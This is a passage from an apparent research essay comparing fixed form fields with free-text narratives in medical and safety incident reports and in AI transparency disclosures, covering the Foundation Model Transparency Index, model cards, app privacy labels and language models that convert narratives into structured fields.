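For the eight types of complication that both formats could record, the fields contained 84% of the complications and the free text 25%. The free text still added 1,345 complications to the 6,867 in the fields, an increase of 19.6%. Clinicians could have recorded these in the fields but wrote them only in the free text.

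The form had no field for the other 7,546 complications that appeared only in free text. The most common of these was pneumonia, which affected 11.6% of patients and was the second most common complication in the whole registry. If the form had included a field for pneumonia, clinicians would presumably have used it for many of those cases. The 54.3% figure therefore largely reflects which complications the form's designers left out.

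The 25% is in turn an unfair measure of free text, because clinicians were supposed to use the box only for complications that had no field of their own. Nobody knows how many complications they would have recorded on a blank page. Of the 11,216 entries that Asperger and colleagues started with, 2,068 were just "yes" or "no" rather than prose.

The registry also shows how the choice of scoring list can decide which format captures more. Fields score 84% and free text 25% on a list of the eight types of complication that both formats could record, but free text leads by 59% to 46% on a list of every complication in the table. Both comparisons use the same patients, clinicians and records. Neither list is neutral, because the form's designers chose which complications got a field, while Asperger and colleagues built their longer list from the free text. Both lists also leave out any complication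 that nobody recorded.

This circularity affects the ultrasound trial too. The template followed the recommendations of the German ultrasound society, and specialists certified by the same society wrote the model reports used for scoring. The template and the scoring list probably overlapped a great deal, so doctors using the template had something close to the scoring list in front of them. The result still has some value because experts had good reasons for choosing those items, but it mostly shows that people cover more of a list when they can see it.

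More complete information may also add little for a particular purpose. Asperger and colleagues tested whether the extra detail helped predict which patients would be living largely independently after 90 days. They measured how often a statistical model gave a higher score to a patient who recovered well than to one who didn't. The figure was 81.9% when the model used the number of complications in the fields, and 84.3% when it used specific complications from both the fields and the free text. Part of the gain may come from using which complications a patient had instead of how many. The gain almost disappeared once the model also included how severe the patient's symptoms were on leaving hospital. A hospital trying to prevent pneumonia would still need the free text, because the fields don't contain any cases of it.

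### Asking about drug reactions

Researchers running drug trials can ask about side effects with a general question, which leaves participants to decide what is worth mentioning, or with a checklist of particular symptoms. *How experiences become data* compared the two in trials of drugs for malaria and HIV, then added in-depth interviews. Participants reported more health problems with the checklist than with the general question, and the interviews revealed some that the checklist had missed. Participants had forgotten some problems or considered them unimportant, and no practical checklist could be long enough to cover everything.

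A blank box and a good interview are both open formats, but they performed very differently. An interviewer can follow up on a vague answer, while someone filling in a blank box gets no such help. The extra information didn't change which reactions the staff attributed to the drugs under study. It might still matter if combining results from many trials revealed a pattern that nobody could see in individual cases.

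Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend on reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients. Dubrall, Christ and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided*, scored 233,516 such reports from Germany for completeness. Each score starts at 1 and falls when information such as the patient's age, the dose or the time between taking the drug and the reaction is missing. A report that lacks only the patient's sex scores 0.70.

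Reports with longer narratives didn't always have more complete fields. The few reports with no narrative had more complete fields than the rest, even though a missing narrative lowers the score. Among the reports with a narrative, those of about 100 words or fewer had the highest scores. Scores fell as narratives approached 125 words, then rose for longer ones. Reporters may sometimes put facts in the narrative instead of the fields, and long narratives may describe complicated cases where some facts are unknown. Dubrall and colleagues counted the words in the narratives but didn't assess the content, so the study can't show whether the narratives made up for gaps in the fields.

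The fields seem to help experts judge cause. In a sample of 479 individually assessed reports, those in which experts judged the drug to be at least a possible cause had more complete fields than those in which they couldn't tell. This makes sense, because it is hard to judge whether a drug caused a reaction without knowing when the patient took it. Reports of medication errors and product faults tended to have less complete fields. Dubrall and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the form was designed for drug reactions, so some facts about errors fit only in the narrative.

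### What narratives add to incident reports

Accident investigators often value narratives for explaining causes. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004), an influential American report on medical errors, calls the narrative the best source for analysing why something went wrong. It also reproduces the advice of a panel that included experts in aviation, nuclear power and blood transfusion, who thought incident reports were useful because they described events. These judgements come from experience rather than an experiment.

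The Institute of Medicine also drew on aviation's long experience with coded reports. An analyst can find an event in a database only if someone coded it properly, and changing ideas about what to code cause the same trouble as in AI taxonomies. The institute's report proposed a common format that would make reports comparable while keeping the narrative.

In America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, narratives can fill gaps in the form. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers use different versions of the form, and Johnson compared how these covered the discovery of a problem. Mechanics could choose from a list that included routine inspection, taxiing and flight. Controllers had no such list, but every version had a note beside the narrative box prompting reporters to explain how the problem was discovered. Analysts then had to find the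 answer in the narrative.

That approach depends on having good readers. At least two analysts, all experienced pilots or controllers, read each report and could contact the reporter with questions. A list takes less work to process but can leave out important answers. The Swiss anaesthesia form, for instance, listed ways someone might detect a problem, such as an alarm or a laboratory result. Johnson was surprised that the list was entirely technical and had no option for a colleague noticing the problem.

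Hospital incident reports in England and Wales also combine structured fields with free text. According to *Diagnostic error in the emergency department*, the structured fields in the national database cover where an incident happened and how much harm the reporter thinks it caused. Reporters use free text to describe the event, what may have contributed to it and what they plan to do about it. Someone who analysed only the structured fields would learn very little about causes.

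Narratives often mention causes. In *Patient safety in prisons*, coders found at least one contributory factor in 82% of 3,652 incident reports from English prisons. But a single factor may not explain much. The most common one, found in 810 reports, was the patient's behaviour, and an investigator can't tell from that whether staff or procedures could have prevented the harm. Free text gives people room to explain an incident, but *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* cites earlier studies in which reports often gave an incomplete account of causes, underlying conditions and follow-up.

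Some information doesn't reach the database in either format. Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the report*, analysed 400 incident reports from a British maternity service and interviewed 14 of its clinicians. Documentation problems appeared in 29% of the reports, and communication problems in 26%. The interviews suggested that staff underreported near misses and the conduct of colleagues. Clinicians mentioned complicated forms, a lack of feedback and worries about speaking up. A study that compares only completed reports will miss what staff don't report, and could favour a long form that discourages people from reporting. Johnson raised the same concern about the Swiss form, which had 20 fields just for things that had limited the harm.

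Asking for less at the start can reduce this burden. An Australian system described by the Institute of Medicine collects a few basic facts about every incident, and information about causes and contributing factors only if the incident harmed someone or could pose a major risk in future. Sidhu and colleagues propose something similar for AI. The first report would include only what the reporter can reasonably be expected to know, and later reports could add technical details and a fuller analysis of causes.

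### Questions that help witnesses remember

The experiment most relevant to AI incident reports comes from workplace safety. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019), in *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, showed students a mock accident involving a forklift driver. They randomly assigned the students to a traditional incident form, which asked them to write down what they remembered, or a form that gave detailed instructions and asked about the people involved, the procedures, the equipment and the surroundings. The analysis included 104 students, of whom 46 used the detailed form.

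Students who used the new form reported significantly more correct details and were more precise. Unlike the ultrasound trial, this experiment measured what people remembered about an event, so students didn't earn credit just for filling in boxes. Both groups wrote in their own words, so the result is evidence for prompted narrative over a blank page.

The new form didn't stop irrelevant information from biasing the accounts. After seeing the accident, some students read that the driver had a poor safety record, and this affected their reports whichever form they used. One weakness of the experiment is that its final sample was smaller than the 128 students MacLean and colleagues had aimed for. They excluded 49 of the original 153 because those students' ratings of the driver's record didn't match what they had read.

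Research on the police version of the form supports the main result. The form was adapted from a written interview that police give to witnesses, and MacLean and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 studies of that interview. The average effect was 1.20 standard deviations, so a typical witness using it reported more correct details than about 88% of witnesses using other formats. In the meta-analysis by Horry (2020), the police version again produced more correct details, but a slightly larger share of what witnesses wrote was wrong, perhaps because people who are encouraged to report everything include some things they aren't sure about. For an investigator who can check the details, the additional correct ones are probably worth the extra errors.

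Sidhu and colleagues recommend similar questions for AI incidents. Instead of asking for the "likely causality", a form could ask the reporter to consider the data, the model, the wider system, how people were using it and how the organisation managed it. Nobody seems to have tested this for AI, but the witness studies give good reason to expect it would help.

### Which results apply to AI?

The finding most likely to apply to AI reports is that people leave out things they know when nobody asks about them. Doctors did this when describing ultrasound images, trial participants when reporting their symptoms, and witnesses when recounting an accident. Software engineers and clinic receptionists would probably do the same when reporting on AI. For example, a receptionist who sees gaps in the diary may not think to mention a recent software update unless a form asks what else changed.

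Fixed lists will probably miss even more in AI than they do in medicine. Doctors have long known that stroke patients get pneumonia, and the German form still had no field for it. AI developers are still discovering how their systems fail, so an AI incident form needs an open box, and someone to read what people write in it, at least as much as a medical form does.

The size of the advantage in the ultrasound trial is much less likely to carry over to AI reports. Specialists broadly agree on which parts of the neck a report should cover, and the experts could write a reference report for each case. The AI field has no equivalent agreement on everything a model card or incident report should contain. The doctors also had the images in front of them, while people reporting AI incidents often lack the system's logs.

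A blank or "normal" answer can also mean something different in an AI report than in a medical one. A trained doctor with a clear image can often see quickly that a gland looks healthy, but a developer can't tell that a model is free of bias without testing it on different groups of people. A developer could tick a box for "no known bias" without running any tests, much as the doctors in the trial had to report structures as unremarkable when they couldn't see them. An AI template would need to separate "tested and found nothing" from "not tested".

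The dental result is a reason not to treat every gap as serious, but it doesn't show that short AI narratives are good enough. The dentists had to decide how to treat a patient, and they had the X-ray beside the report. People read a system card for many reasons, usually without access to the tests behind it. A detail a customer doesn't need may be essential to a regulator or to an engineer investigating the same fault in another product.

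Motives also differ. The doctors in the trial were describing someone else's body and had no obvious reason to hide what they saw, whereas a company may have a lot to lose by describing the risks of its own product. The medical studies are therefore a better guide to reports from users, nurses and outside researchers than to system cards. Even hospital staff, who face much smaller consequences than a company might, seem to avoid reporting some things about their colleagues.

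Researchers could adapt the forklift experiment to AI by showing people a recording of an agent making a mistake and randomly assigning them to report it in structured fields, on a blank page or as a prompted narrative. The results would be fairly direct evidence of which format captures more from users and bystanders, though not from companies with a product to protect.

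## Do fixed questions bring out more information or only box-ticking?

Unlike the students in the forklift experiment, a company describing its own product often has something to hide. Whether the company answers a fixed question usefully therefore depends partly on what readers will conclude if it leaves the answer blank.

### When silence counts as bad news

Economists have argued that suspicious readers can force companies to disclose what they know. Suppose four companies sell booking agents like the one in the clinic. Each has run the same test and knows how many serious failures its agent has per 1,000 tasks. Customers know that all four ran the test but don't know the results. Publishing is free, and nobody can publish a false result.

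| Company | Serious failures per 1,000 tasks | What customers assume if it stays silent | Does it publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 (the average of all four) | Yes |
| B | 4 | 6 (the average of all four) | Yes |
| C | 7 | 9.5 (the average of C and D) | Yes |
| D | 12 | 12 | It makes no difference |

If all four stay silent, customers assume the average, which is 6. A and B are better than that, so they publish. Customers now know that a silent company is either C or D and assume 9.5, so C publishes too. Only D is left, and customers can infer its result from its silence.

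This is called unravelling, and Grossman and Milgrom both published versions of it in 1981. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), their result is that only the worst type of company stays silent if disclosure is free and readers know the company has the information.

Readers also have to know what the company could have told them, and a shared template can show them. If all four companies fill in a card with the field "serious failures per 1,000 tasks", customers can see D's blank next to the other three companies' numbers. If each company chooses its own headings instead, D can write thirty pages about its commitment to patients without giving a failure rate, and few customers will notice.

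The argument can fail in several ways. Publishing may hurt a company, for instance by showing rivals how it tests its products. Suppose the harm to each company equals that of four extra failures per 1,000 tasks. A still publishes, because 1 + 4 = 5 is better than the four-company average of 6. The other three average about 7.7, which is better than B's 4 + 4 = 8, so B stays silent. C and D stay silent too, and customers can't tell B from D, which fails three times as often.

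If customers instead assume the worst about every silent company, they treat silence as a 12, so B (at 8) and C (at 11) both publish, and D's silence again gives it away. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that full disclosure can survive some costs if readers are pessimistic enough about silence, as long as publishing never leaves a company worse off than the readers' worst assumption would.

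A company may also lack the information. Suppose publishing is free again, but a fifth company, E, never ran the test, and customers who knew this would guess that its agent has 6 failures. If they can't tell E from D, they assume 9 for both, so D looks better than it is and E looks worse. E would like to prove that it never ran the test, but that is hard to do. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unravelling fails in many models for this reason. The problem is probably common in AI, where many developers haven't tested for the risks that readers care about.

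Products also have more than one attribute, and customers want different things. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that a company may then withhold information about quality even when disclosure is free and its product is good.

Finally, readers may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of those on the receiving end were less suspicious of silence than they should have been, unless they got repeated feedback. Someone choosing an AI model rarely gets that feedback, because they may never find out what a silent developer knew. An article on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, concludes that policymakers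 should help customers interpret silence. A public table showing which developers answered which questions is one way to do that.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, has provided such a table for AI companies since 2023. It scores the companies behind foundation models, large models that people adapt to many tasks. A company gets one point for each fact it discloses from a list of 100. The list includes how much energy the company used in training and whether outsiders evaluated the model's risks.

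| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that filed their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In the 2023 round of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the team searched for public information and scored what it found. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the questions and the standard for awarding a point but asked the companies to answer each question in a report. The change is close to a natural experiment on what happens when companies have to answer a fixed list of questions instead of choosing what to write about.

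Roughly two-thirds of the 21-point rise in the average score came from facts that had not been public. The companies disclosed something new for 16.6 questions on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without those points, it would have been about 44. For example, the AI company Writer revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the process. The published reports mark which answers were new. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for instance, marks the entry for the size of the training data as already public.

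Companies' responses varied widely. Three companies were scored on the same questions and the same model in both years. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for Jurassic-2, Meta gained six for Llama 2, and OpenAI gained one for GPT-4. In its only new disclosure, OpenAI clarified that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

Fixed questions also led companies to disclose what they didn't do. The score for data labour, which covers the people paid to write or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three companies stated that they used no outside workers. Without those three, the score was 36%. A company writing freely has little reason to mention something it doesn't do, even though readers may need to know.

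The group of companies scored in 2024 changed along with the format. Five of the 19 companies the team contacted didn't file, including Cohere and Inflection, which it had scored the year before. Those that filed may have been more willing to disclose anyway, and some took part because customers had asked about transparency. But all eight companies scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average, so the change in companies doesn't fully explain the rise.

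After the first scoring, the team also spent weeks discussing the answers with the companies by email and video call. The effect of this follow-up is easier to see in the 2025 round. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers to 18.9 questions on average after seeing their first scores, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. Companies would probably disclose less on a form without follow-up, just as patients report less in a blank box than to an interviewer.

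### Did companies become less open in 2025?

Much of the 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 came from a change in who took part. Only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to file, compared with 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team wrote the first drafts of the other six reports itself, using public information and an AI agent to help with the search. The published scores look very different when grouped by who filed than they do in the overall average.

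| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven that filed in both years | 56 | 54 |
| Two that filed only in 2024 (Anthropic and Mistral) | 53 | 32 |
| Four new to the index, none of which filed | – | 21.5 |

Two of the three top scorers from 2024 dropped out of the index. The seven companies that kept filing scored almost the same on average as before, even though most of the questions were new and several were harder.

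The seven companies that filed a report averaged 54 and the six that didn't averaged 25, but filing may not explain the whole gap, because secretive companies may be less likely to file. Wan and colleagues checked this with six questions about things that are public by nature, such as whether anyone can download the model. A company can't gain points on these by writing a better report. Those that filed averaged 4.6 out of 6 and the others averaged 3.5. So the companies that filed seem more open in general, but this difference is much smaller than the overall gap. Filing itself probably explains some of the rest, especially on data and computing power, where outsiders can find little.

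Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. These changes are easy to spot when the question stays the same, because readers can compare the answers from each year directly. Zhu had to compare whole documents to find similar changes in safety frameworks.

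Individual results also differed widely from the average for the seven companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Because 91 of the 100 questions were new or reworked, nobody can say how much of each loss came from harder questions and how much from greater secrecy.

The results also show that AI companies are far from the full disclosure that unravelling would produce. Ten of the 13 scored below 50 in 2025, with xAI and Midjourney at 14, so the public ranking evidently didn't get them to answer. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for this information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products. This fits the economists' argument that silence hurts a company only if its customers care, but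 Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

### Box-ticking inside the index

Under the original rules, a company could earn a point on this question with any clear description of multiple capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues give the example of a developer describing a language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model.

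For 2025, the team asked which capabilities each company had worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A company can't answer this properly with a phrase that fits every model. Seven of the 13 companies answered well enough to earn a point. The average score for questions about capabilities fell from 89% to 40%, partly because the team added a question on whether test material had leaked into the training data, which no company answered adequately.

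Companies also tended to answer the questions that required the least work. In 2024, 12 of the 14 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them with examples, but only five had evaluated unintended harm and four had evaluated deliberate misuse. A reader who saw only that a company had "covered risks" would not know whether it had tested for them.

In 2025, the team gave companies a sample answer for each question, which made the reports easier to compare but also gave companies wording to copy. IBM, which scored 95 points, followed the samples' format in almost every answer. One question asks how a company pays for licensed data. The sample answer describes one payment and says the company can't discuss two others "due to contractual terms that prohibit public disclosure". In Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM repeats those words about one of its suppliers, Webhose.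 The answer may well be true, and it met the standard, but readers learn only that IBM pays the other three suppliers a licence fee.

IBM explains the purpose of eight steps in preparing its data, and for four of them it says only that the step "improves the quality of the data for training". An engineer learns almost nothing from that explanation, but IBM still earned the point for it.

Other answers in the same report are informative. IBM names its web crawler and its data suppliers, and estimates that training took 5.66 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. It explains that it multiplied 832,102 hours of chip time by a measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The multiplication is correct, but readers can't check either of those numbers, or IBM's estimate that 80% of its text is in English. The 80% estimate matches the figure in the sample answer, which may be a coincidence. IBM's score of 95 therefore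 measures how complete its answers are, not how accurate.

Refusals can become formulaic too. For 27 of the 100 questions, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary. Google said it didn't publicly disclose information for 30 questions and sometimes gave a more specific reason, such as the risk that details of its training data would help someone tamper with that data. Readers can dispute a specific reason. Even a stock explanation is better than the silence it replaced, because it confirms that the company saw the question and chose not to answer.

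Stricter questions may also put companies off. Among the companies that declined to take part in 2025, one said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company that sells to businesses. Nobody knows whether the new questions contributed to the fall from 14 reports to seven, but the people who run a voluntary scheme have to consider that companies can avoid every difficult question by not filing a report.

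### Conference checklists and privacy labels

Researchers who submit papers to machine learning conferences also have to answer fixed questions. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, introduced a checklist about how authors had run and reported their experiments. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers that came with code rose from just under half in 2018 to nearly three-quarters in 2019. But NeurIPS also introduced a policy that year encouraging authors to share their code, and this probably contributed more to the increase than the checklist did.

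The checklist answers were less impressive. For more than a third of submissions, the authors marked error bars, which show how uncertain a result is, as not applicable. Some of those papers were purely theoretical, but probably too few to explain all of these answers. Authors can easily avoid a difficult question by answering "not applicable" if nobody asks why it doesn't apply. About a third of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them judge a paper.

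App privacy labels show what can happen when companies fill in a form and nobody routinely checks the answers. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, using a fixed list of categories, and it displays the resulting label on the app's App Store page. Researchers can test these claims by running an app and recording where it sends data.

*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022), a study of 1,759 iPhone apps, compared apps' privacy labels with their behaviour. About a fifth of the apps had labels stating that they collected no data. Roughly four in five of those contained software from at least one tracking company, and more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company as soon as they launched. These aren't exact error rates, because containing tracking software doesn't prove that an app collected data as Apple defines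 it, but they are far too high for a user to rely on the label.

Some developers may have lied, but others probably didn't know what the advertising and analytics software in their apps was doing. AI developers who build on someone else's model are in a similar position. An entry under "data collected" or "known risks" can be false because the person who filled it in didn't know the correct answer.

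The fixed answers at least made the claims easy to check, as with the licence fields on Hugging Face. Because an app either contacts a tracking company or doesn't, researchers could compare the labels with the behaviour of hundreds of apps.

### Boilerplate in free text

Free text can also become box-ticking when writers fill it with boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any product. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About three-quarters of their cards had some safety-specific content, but much of it consisted of general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested the model or what had gone wrong. The amount of safety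 vocabulary in a card depended mostly on which company wrote it and was almost unrelated to how often the model was downloaded. This suggests that many safety sections reflect a company's house style more than the particular model.

Companies have much more practice with this kind of writing in their financial reports. Those listed on US stock exchanges must describe the main risks to their business each year, and they do so in prose. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific these descriptions were by counting details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific descriptions, which suggests that investors learned more from them. The study doesn't show that making companies add names and numbers to vague descriptions would have the same effect, because companies with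 more to report may also write more specifically.

A vague warning can also mislead. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle charges by the US financial regulator over its risk disclosures. It had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, when it had known for more than two years that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. Similarly, a developer could write "Our model may produce harmful content" before testing the model, or after finding that it does so in one conversation out of five, and the reader wouldn't know which. A fixed question such as "How often did this happen in your tests?" separates the two cases.

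Numerical fields can also be uninformative. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general ability as improvements in safety. In *Safetywashing*, they found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable overall. A developer could therefore enter a higher number in a "safety score" field every year without doing any safety work. The field would be more useful if developers also reported how much the score had improved compared with other models of similar ability.

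Bommasani and colleagues raise a related concern about their own index, which is that a company can use disclosure to avoid further scrutiny or treat the score as a game. It can do either with vague prose or a thoroughly completed form. A reader can ask the company to replace a vague paragraph with a number, but if the company already supplies a number that means little, someone has to redesign the question.

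### Questions that are harder to answer emptily

The evidence from the index, the checklists and the labels suggests several ways to make box-ticking harder. The table applies them to a form for the clinic's booking agent.

| Rule | A question that is easy to answer emptily | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a specific answer | What are the agent's limitations? | On which test did the agent do worst, and what was its score? |
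| Separate "unknown" from "withheld" | How many patients missed appointments? (blank allowed) | Give a number, or choose "we have not counted" or "we have counted but will not publish" |
| Require a reason for omission | Is this information confidential? | What harm would publication cause, and which independent body has seen the answer? |
| Ask for evidence | Does a manager approve large cancellations? | Attach the log of the last ten requests for approval |
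| Audit a sample | I confirm that these answers are correct | An auditor will check 20 answers, chosen after you file |

The first rule has the best evidence. The forklift experiment supports it by showing that specific questions help willing witnesses remember more, but it didn't test whether they prevent evasion. The main evidence on evasion is the change to the index's capabilities question, which removed credit for an empty answer. STREAM, the standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, relies on the same principle. Specific questions also seem easier to score. Two members of the index team agreed on 89.4% of their judgements in 2025, up from 85.3% in 2024, although the companies and their answers had changed too.

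Separating "unknown" from "withheld" addresses the problem of company E, which never ran the test. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies sometimes had the information but didn't want to publish it, often for legal or commercial reasons. Other times they didn't have it, because nobody had collected it or because it belonged to someone else, such as a cloud provider. Since 2025, a company can earn a point by stating that it doesn't have certain information and naming who does. Nobody has compared forms with and without this option. Company D might choose "we have not tested" to look like E, so the option works best where an outsider could later find the test results and penalise the false answer.

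Requiring companies to explain omissions has had mixed results. Google's explanations were sometimes specific to the question, while Anthropic gave the same one each time. A form could require a reason specific to the question or, like STREAM, ask the company to show the answer to an independent body. Neither approach has been properly tested with AI companies.

Asking for evidence makes empty answers much harder to give, but it also greatly reduces the number of answers. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies in the index published evaluations of what their models could do, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. One did so for its risk evaluations, and none did for the measures meant to reduce those risks. A regulator who accepted only repeatable results would have received very few. It may be best to ask for the result and the evidence in separate fields, so that companies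 still report their results and readers can see which results have no supporting evidence.

Auditing every answer would be expensive, but a fairly small random sample can catch a company that gives many false answers. Suppose ten of a company's 100 answers are false. An auditor who checks five at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 raises that to about 90%. If only one answer is false, checking 20 gives a 20% chance of finding it, so auditors should check the most important answers every time. They would also need access to the company's test records and logs. No AI disclosure scheme appears to have tested whether random audits make companies answer more honestly.

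## Can language models turn narratives into fields?

Fixed questions can prompt people to report facts they would otherwise omit, but they take time to answer and miss whatever the form's designer didn't foresee. One proposal would keep both formats by letting reporters write freely and having a language model fill in the fields afterwards. Investigators could then read the full account, while analysts could use the coded fields for counts.

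### From a paragraph to a form

The software has to complete five steps for each field. The table applies them to the clinic's narrative about its booking agent.

| Step | In the clinic's narrative | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the passage | "A nurse traced the cancellation" gives the detection | The software picks the receptionist, who saw the gaps two days earlier |
| Extract the value | "Two days later" becomes 6 March 2026 | The narrative doesn't give the date of the Tuesday when it all began |
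| Map it to a category | A missed check-up for a wound infection becomes "physical harm" | Nobody has established that the delay made the infection worse |
| Link back to the source | The software stores the sentence beside the answer | The sentence doesn't support the answer |
| Mark what is absent | "System version: not stated" | The software enters a likely version number |

The link to the source lets a person check an answer without rereading the whole report. Annotators who code technical causes for the AI Incident Database already store a supporting passage with each label, but they do it by hand.

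Software can fail at the last step in two ways. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of programs that pull structured data out of documents, counts an omission when the program leaves out a value that is in the document, and a hallucination when it supplies a value that isn't. Someone might notice the gap left by an omission, but an invented version number looks like a real one.

### Model cards written from a model's files

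*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* tested the whole process on 48 Hugging Face models. The researchers started with the 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long English cards, at most one per organisation, so the models tested are far better documented than most. They removed each model's card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining files, plus any research paper about the model. Gemini had to fill in a 32-section template, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain the answer.

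Two language models then checked each section against the files it cited, and a third settled disagreements. They found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three wrong sections in each of the others. In total they judged about 31 sections wrong, roughly 3% of the sections with any content. But one of the two main checkers was Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, and nobody confirmed the verdicts by hand.

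In most of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset. Some of the sources also contradicted each other. The paper on Whisper, a speech recognition model, lists 80 audio input channels, but the settings file for the version in the study lists 128. The generated card repeated the paper's figure.

The researchers also generated cards again without the research papers, which 26 of the models had.

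| Section of the card | Empty with all files (48 cards) | Empty without the paper (26 cards) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | 0% | 0% |
| Training details | 4% | 4% |
| Out-of-scope uses | 33% | 73% |
| Ethical considerations | 31% | 69% |
| Overall test results | 42% | 88% |
| Reasons for choosing the training data | 44% | 100% |
| Results for combinations of groups, such as older women | 85% | 100% |
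| All 32 sections | 35% | 68% |

The first column includes 22 models that never had a paper, so the table probably understates how much the papers contributed. Without the paper, the software could still describe the model's type and training from the technical files, but it lost most of the safety information. A company that doesn't want to discuss its model's limits could get the same result by keeping its test reports out of the folder.

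Leaving a section empty was the right response to a missing paper. The same researchers got less reassuring results when they had an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, sort the text of the 48 existing cards into the template. This task is closer to turning a narrative into fields, because the text was already written. Half of the sorted cards kept at least 93.8% of the original information, but the worst kept only 47.9%. Of 1,440 sections, 28 contained misplaced text.

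But 147 sections (10.2%) contained text that the original card didn't support. This was most common in the sections on intended users and ethical considerations, each of which had unsupported text in 15 of the 48 cards. In ten cards, the software had copied the template's description of the ethics section into that section, so a program that checked only for text under the heading would have passed all ten.

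### How accurately do models code safety narratives?

Models do well when a report contains the answer and the categories are broad. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* used OpenAI's o4-mini on incident reports from a Swedish health region. On a test sample of 200 reports, the model's labels for whether an incident involved medication matched those of two pharmacists 96.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 76.5% when it had to choose a subcategory. In the German Stroke Registry, where over half of the complications appeared only in free text, a model's labels closely matched those of two doctors.

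Judging AI incidents may be harder. In a small 2024 pilot on AI security incidents, ChatGPT agreed with the human coders less often than the coders agreed with each other, though today's models are much stronger. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to independently sort 6,639 AI incidents into 20 categories or mark them as out of scope. Disagreements between the models show which incidents are hard to classify, but models with similar training can make the same mistake. According to the study, its counts of AI harms are less reliable than its counts of security problems.

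Police crash reports offer a larger test, because officers record the same crash in both formats. Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, to read the narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and fill in six fields for each, then compared the answers with the official database. The models could return a code for "unknown".

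| Field | Agreement with the database, lowest to highest model | Crashes where all six models returned "unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 58–98% | 0% |
| Type of collision | 53–79% | 1% |
| Type of intersection | 1–44% | 41% |
| In a road-work zone | 0.2–9% | 82% |
| Road surface (wet, dry, icy) | about 1% | 96% |
| Light (day, dusk, dark) | under 1% | over 99% |

The models gave a specific answer for only 25% to 43% of the values, and those answers matched the database 88% to 95% of the time. They answered "unknown" for the rest, which lowered their scores because "unknown" counted as a disagreement whenever the database had an answer. The database had one for all but 50 of the more than 25,000 values.

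The most likely explanation is that officers ticked a box for light and road surface and then didn't mention them in the narrative, which averaged 35 words. If so, a better model couldn't recover these details from the narrative either. Bharati and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis because they didn't check what each narrative contained, but their figures support it. They also ran a simple program that searched for words such as "dark", "wet" and "ice", and its overall results imply that it filled these two fields in under 2% of cases.

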